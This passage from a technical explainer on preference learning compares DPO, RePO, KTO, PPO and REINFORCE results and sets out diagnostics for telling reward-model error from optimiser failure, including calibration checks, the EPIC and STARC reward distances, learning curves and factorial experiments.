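RePO beat DPO by 4 to 16 points in these tests, but the improvement is weak evidence about human judgment because no person supplied the labels. For instruction following, GPT-5-mini scored each complete response on four criteria. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final answer was correct. Neither method required predicting how an unfinished response might continue. KTO, which is based on different assumptions about human psychology, improved on DPO by similar amounts and beat RePO in three of the four columns. Kim and colleagues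 set KTO's two weights to the same value, so its advantage over DPO did not depend on treating losses as worse than gains.

A simpler version of RePO that has no information about which model wrote each response did about as well as the full version, scoring 59.9 on Arena-Hard and 65.7 on MATH at 4B. This suggests that the benefit comes from the shape of the objective rather than from the assumption that raters consider which model wrote a response.

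Tuning may explain some of the lead in mathematics. Kim and colleagues searched for good settings only for RePO and its simpler version, and chose a learning rate ten times as high as the other methods'. DPO lowered the 4B model's MATH score from 61.2% to 56.7%, which suggests that its settings were poor.

Additional data gave DPO much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues cut the ends off correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution is preferred to the shortened one. On school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of a 1.7B-parameter model trained with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, nearly two-thirds of the way to RePO's 80.5%. RePO's accuracy hardly changed with the added pairs. The size of the original gap is uncertain because DPO scored 77.3% with a 1.7B model in the main comparison.

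### What changed the trained models most

Wang and colleagues then trained chatbots with their data, varying the formula, the labels and the algorithm within one study. They started each time from the same 70B model, which scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval and 55.7 on Arena-Hard.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Scores on AlpacaEval | Scores on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, margin or weighted loss | DPO and the comparison labels | 40.4, 41.1, 41.0 | 52.8, 52.6, 52.9 |
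| Comparisons computed from ratings, or made directly | DPO | 32.6, 40.4 | 47.7, 52.8 |
| PPO or REINFORCE | The reward model | 43.8, 57.6 | 58.6, 85.0 |

Changing the preference model's formula moved the Arena-Hard score by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Asking annotators directly which response they preferred, instead of inferring it from their ratings, added 5 points. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE added 26 points. Part of that gain may reflect differences in settings and effort, since REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses in each training step. The model trained with REINFORCE also gave longer responses, and its lead was smaller on the length-corrected AlpacaEval. Even so, judged by the spread in scores, the algorithm mattered far more than the formula.

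The result doesn't extend to assumptions about raters, because the team removed most of the disagreement before training. They discarded the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% of samples in which the annotators' preferences roughly cancelled out. A model that allows raters to want different things would have had little disagreement left to capture in the remaining pairs. The labels in HH-RLHF, which has two conflicting instructions, contain far more disagreement. On that dataset, modelling the disagreement did not help by itself, but modelling it and then acting cautiously on it nearly halved the jailbreak rate.

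## How to test which choice limits the result

Wang and colleagues varied both the preference formula and the algorithm in one study, but only one at a time, so we can't tell from their scores whether a better formula would have gained more under a stronger algorithm. To investigate a particular system, a developer can check whether the preference model fits the labels, then replace single parts of the system with perfect ones, then add data, and finally train every combination of preference model and algorithm. The last step takes the most resources, and the earlier ones sometimes make it unnecessary.

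### Check whether the preference model fits the labels

The simplest check is to fit each preference model to some of the labels and measure its loss on the rest. In the delivery game, the regret model had a lower loss than the partial return model, but this comparison worked because the experimenters knew the reward function. Held-out loss separates the two models only when the developer knows the reward function or restricts its form. Otherwise, the network can assign any number to any step, so both models sum an unrestricted function over each segment and in practice reach the same loss.

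An average loss can also hide where a model's predictions are wrong. To check calibration, the developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the predictions in each bin with what people chose. When the model gives one option a 90% probability, people should choose that option about 90% of the time. If annotators press the wrong key 10% of the time, no option can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so any prediction above 90% is too confident. Repeating the check for each group of annotators is useful because errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall average.

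The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds around any three outcomes to sum to zero, but in the earlier example with reversed labels the sum is off by 0.56. A search for cycles would not detect this mismatch, because the best outcome still beats the middle one and the middle one still beats the worst. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 290 labels on each of the three pairs, but ordinary datasets rarely label a pair more than a few times. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for whole datasets and shows that it works under conditions similar to those needed to estimate the scores.

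Testing for the warning sign that Pukdee and colleagues describe, dependence between the chosen and rejected responses, doesn't require repeated labels. Standard independence tests can detect it in simple settings, though Pukdee and colleagues expect this to be difficult for data as complex as text. Finding dependence is only a warning, because scores can sometimes reproduce the choices even when the responses are dependent.

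The most informative check is whether the model's errors depend on something it leaves out. Knox and colleagues grouped the delivery pairs by their difference in partial return. Within each of the two groups with enough data, participants favoured the van whose position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). People who judged by partial return alone would have had no reason to do this.

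A developer who doesn't know the true reward can subtract the predicted probability from each label and look for patterns in the differences. If the differences depend on which annotator answered or which response appeared on the left, the preference model is missing something. If they depend on the length of the response, the reward network may have failed to learn a feature it had access to.

None of these checks shows that a poor fit does harm. In the first section's grid example, the partial-return program learned the wrong reward but still found the shortest route.

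### Replace one part with a perfect one

A policy can do badly because its reward was wrong or because the optimiser failed to follow a good one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the policy's score alone can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, a developer can train a policy on the true reward with the same optimiser, and separately compute the exact best policy for the learned reward.

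Suppose a system scores 0.60 out of 1. If replacing its learned reward with the true reward raises the score to 0.65, and replacing its optimiser with exact planning raises it to 0.85, the optimiser is the main limit. If the figures are reversed, the learned reward is the main limit. Each replacement may also help little on its own, because a poor optimiser can't make full use of a good reward and exact planning exploits the errors in a poor one.

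Gleave and colleagues ran the first of these tests in a maze where a moving point has to get round a wall to a goal. They used simulated data to learn rewards in several ways, then trained policies on each reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores are average returns under the true reward, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Reward used to train the policy | Original maze | Maze with the wall moved |
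|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | −27.3 | −22.7 |

In the original maze, replacing the preference-based reward with the true one improved the score by only 0.4, so the preference-based reward was not what limited the policy. In the second maze, the preference-based reward led to a better score than the true reward did. An exact planner using the true reward would have scored at least as well, so unless the gap is due to chance, the optimiser failed to find the best policy for the true reward.

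The method that learned a reward from demonstrations also trained a policy alongside it, and that policy scored −5.4 in the original maze. Policies trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3, so a developer who looked only at the first policy would have approved a bad reward.

An imperfect optimiser can also do better with a wrong reward than with the right one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, a response's score in the policy rises at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.1% for the best response and 10% for the mediocre one, the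 mediocre response's score initially rises 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. A small gain from switching to the true reward therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward was accurate.

A large gain from using the true reward doesn't prove that the preference model was at fault, because the true reward also replaces the labels and the reward network. With simulated people, a researcher can isolate the preference model by giving the learner the exact rule those people use to choose and keeping the labels and the network the same.

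Nobody has the true reward or an exact planner for a chatbot, but developers can run a check that needs neither. They take another policy whose responses people clearly prefer, perhaps from a different training run, and compute the KL-penalised training objective for both policies. If the preferred policy has the higher value, the optimiser failed to find a policy that scores better on the objective. If it has the lower value, the objective is wrong, and a better optimiser would not help.

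### Judge the reward without training a policy

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often rank reward models by how many held-out preferences they predict correctly. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) warned against relying on this. Developers train the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to score highly on the reward model, and then evaluate the policy with other tests. Success at one step may not carry over to the next, a problem they call objective mismatch. At the time, reward models typically reached at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out labels. Lambert and Calandra recommended studying one part while holding the others fixed.

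Later measurements suggest that how much a reward model's accuracy helps depends on the algorithm. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how often 113 reward models picked the one correct response out of four. They then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

With PPO, the relationship between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy largely disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because the team had built them from a different line of models than the policy. Best-of-n only chooses among responses the starting model writes, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses unlike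 any in the benchmark.

Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They also tried a more lenient measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the average of the language model's own responses, since training is then unlikely to make that response more common. This measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

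*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with comparable accuracy. Training with one steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, while training with the other made the policy's performance collapse even as its reward kept rising. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's benchmark score mattered less than how easily a policy could exploit the model. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

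When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, the researcher can measure how far the learned reward is from it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this because it doesn't require training a policy. The measure has to ignore changes to the reward that don't affect the best policy. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The best policy stays the same because the additions along a path cancel except at the two ends.

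Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes any shaping from both rewards:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the effect cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and the distance is

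$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This gives 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward is harmless, and EPIC correctly reflects this. In a deterministic task, the optimal advantage is the true reward with shaping by Φ = V\*, so the EPIC distance between the two is 0.

It can also reveal errors that a policy test would miss. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards at a distance of 0.27 have the same best policy on firm ground. On slippery ground, only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

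A small distance D limits how much reward an agent can lose by following the learned reward, but the guarantee is loose. Gleave and colleagues bound the loss by 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is at least 1. At D = 1/16, the bound is at least as large as the total an agent would get by earning a reward of typical size at every step, so at larger distances it guarantees very little.

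The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which moves the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one everywhere except at a rarely visited spot in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. When they sampled random moves, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for the reward learned from preferences. But the policy trained on the reward they built scored −30.4. When they mixed random moves with an expert's, that reward's distance rose to 0.397.

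In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed the distance that Skalse and Abate later used to study misspecification. Unlike EPIC, this distance also ignores changes that leave each action's average reward the same, such as the different rewards for landing on a slippery floor. Computing it therefore requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, or at least sampling from the environment, but a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss in that environment.

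Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. But in a continuous robot-arm task, sampling noise raised the estimated STARC distance for an equivalent reward from 0 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2. The exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a developer could not have recognised the equivalent reward from its distance alone.

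On Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1, 0.71 is a better reference point for unrelated rewards than their figure of about 0.5, because half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in larger clusters of similar rewards. This is risky for testing a preference model, because several rewards learned under the Bradley–Terry model may agree only because they share its error. It is safer to compare the rewards that two preference models produce from the same labels. If the distance between those rewards is close to 0 over a broad sample of moves, the choice between the two models can hardly change the best policy.

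### Read the learning curve

A learning curve plots the held-out loss, or the policy's score, against the number of labels. If the curve is still improving, the developer may only need more data. If it is flat, there may be nothing left to learn. When people choose one option in a pair 86% of the time, no model can get its average loss on that pair below 0.40. The developer can estimate this floor by collecting repeated labels on a sample of pairs, and then needs to explain only the loss above it.

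The gap can come from a wrong preference model or from a reward network that is too small. The way to tell them apart is to change one of them at a time:

| Change | Result if the network is too small | Result if the preference model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, same formula | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| Same network, better formula | Most of the gap remains | The gap shrinks |
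| Artificial labels that follow the assumed formula, same small network | The gap remains | The gap disappears |

For the last test, the developer fits a larger network, uses its scores to generate labels by the assumed formula, and trains the small network on those labels. The formula is then correct by construction, so any remaining gap comes from the small network. With DPO, the developer has to enlarge the policy, because it also serves as the reward model.

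Both problems can be present at once, and a flat stretch is easy to misread. The intermediate results of Pukdee and colleagues' simulation show why. The table gives the average error in the predicted choice frequencies, in percentage points:

| Comparisons | Preference model correct | Preference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
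| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Both error curves are almost flat from 128 to 512 comparisons and then fall. At the largest numbers of comparisons, the correct model's error has nearly stopped falling, while the wrong model's is still falling. The developer can identify the wrong model by how much error remains, but not by the slope of its curve, and so needs the floor for comparison.

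Badly chosen pairs can also keep a curve flat. In further simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when the compared pairs provided little information about the responses used for testing. Choosing more informative pairs helped only if the responses' true scores were far enough apart. When scores are close together, learning is slow, which can look like a plateau. Spacing the scores of the same 16 items evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when labels were scarce, but the advantage shrank as labels accumulated. Before concluding that the formula is the problem, a developer should add some labels on different kinds of pairs.

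### Train every combination

To compare the effects of the two choices directly, a researcher has to train each preference model with each algorithm on the same labels. Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark and Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO both keep the preference model fixed, so neither makes this comparison.

Such an experiment is possible with language models, even though DPO combines reward learning and policy training. A researcher could test two preference models, plain Bradley–Terry and a version that allows for reversed labels, in both two-stage RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, each would be used to fit the reward model. In DPO, the reversed-label version would replace the logistic function in the loss, while plain Bradley–Terry would leave it unchanged. The four combinations would differ only in preference model and learning algorithm.

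Suppose preference models A and B lead to these scores under three optimisers (the figures are invented):

| | Failing optimiser | Weak optimiser | Strong optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first comparison uses only the weak and strong optimisers. Switching from A to B gains 0.18 under the weak optimiser and 0.26 under the strong one, so the average effect of the preference model is 0.22. Switching from the weak to the strong optimiser gains 0.06 with A and 0.14 with B, so the average effect of the optimiser is 0.10. The gain from the strong optimiser is 0.08 larger with B, the better preference model, which an experiment using only A would have missed.

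In a two-by-two comparison, only two of the four scores determine which effect is larger. The model effect minus the optimiser effect equals B's score with the weak optimiser minus A's score with the strong one, here 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A researcher with a small budget who only wants to know which effect is larger should therefore spend most of it on those two combinations.

Replacing the weak optimiser with the failing one lowers the model effect to 0.155 and raises the optimiser effect to 0.585. This reverses the ranking, even though the preference models are the same. Because a researcher can produce either ranking by choosing which options to include, the comparison should cover only options that a competent developer would consider, and the report should give every score as well as the averages.

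Unequal tuning can have the same effect as a failing optimiser. Each combination of preference model and learning algorithm needs its own tuning, with the same number of trial settings, because settings tuned for one model and copied to another favour the first.

These differences should also be compared with the random variation between runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and each combination gets five runs. The 0.12 difference between the two effects is 3.8 standard errors, which is convincing. The 0.08 difference between the optimiser gains is only 1.8 standard errors, and reaching two would take seven runs per combination. Each run should start with a new sample of labels and a newly trained reward model, because repeating only the policy training understates the variation.

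Policies should not be scored with a reward learned under one of the preference models being compared. In the example with reversed labels, the uncorrected program's decision to turn down the gamble was correct according to its own fitted reward. A judge trained under the Bradley–Terry model on the same labels could likewise score a policy's mistakes as correct. Fresh human judgments avoid this problem, as does an automatic test of whether the task succeeded. If the judge has to be a model, a second judge of a different kind is a useful check. Shang and colleagues repeated their comparison with another reward model and with a GPT judge, and found similar trends.

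These averages show how much the available options differ, but not why the best combination in the example scores only 0.84 out of a possible 1. To find the source of the missing 0.16, the developer has to return to the second step and replace the parts of that system with perfect ones.
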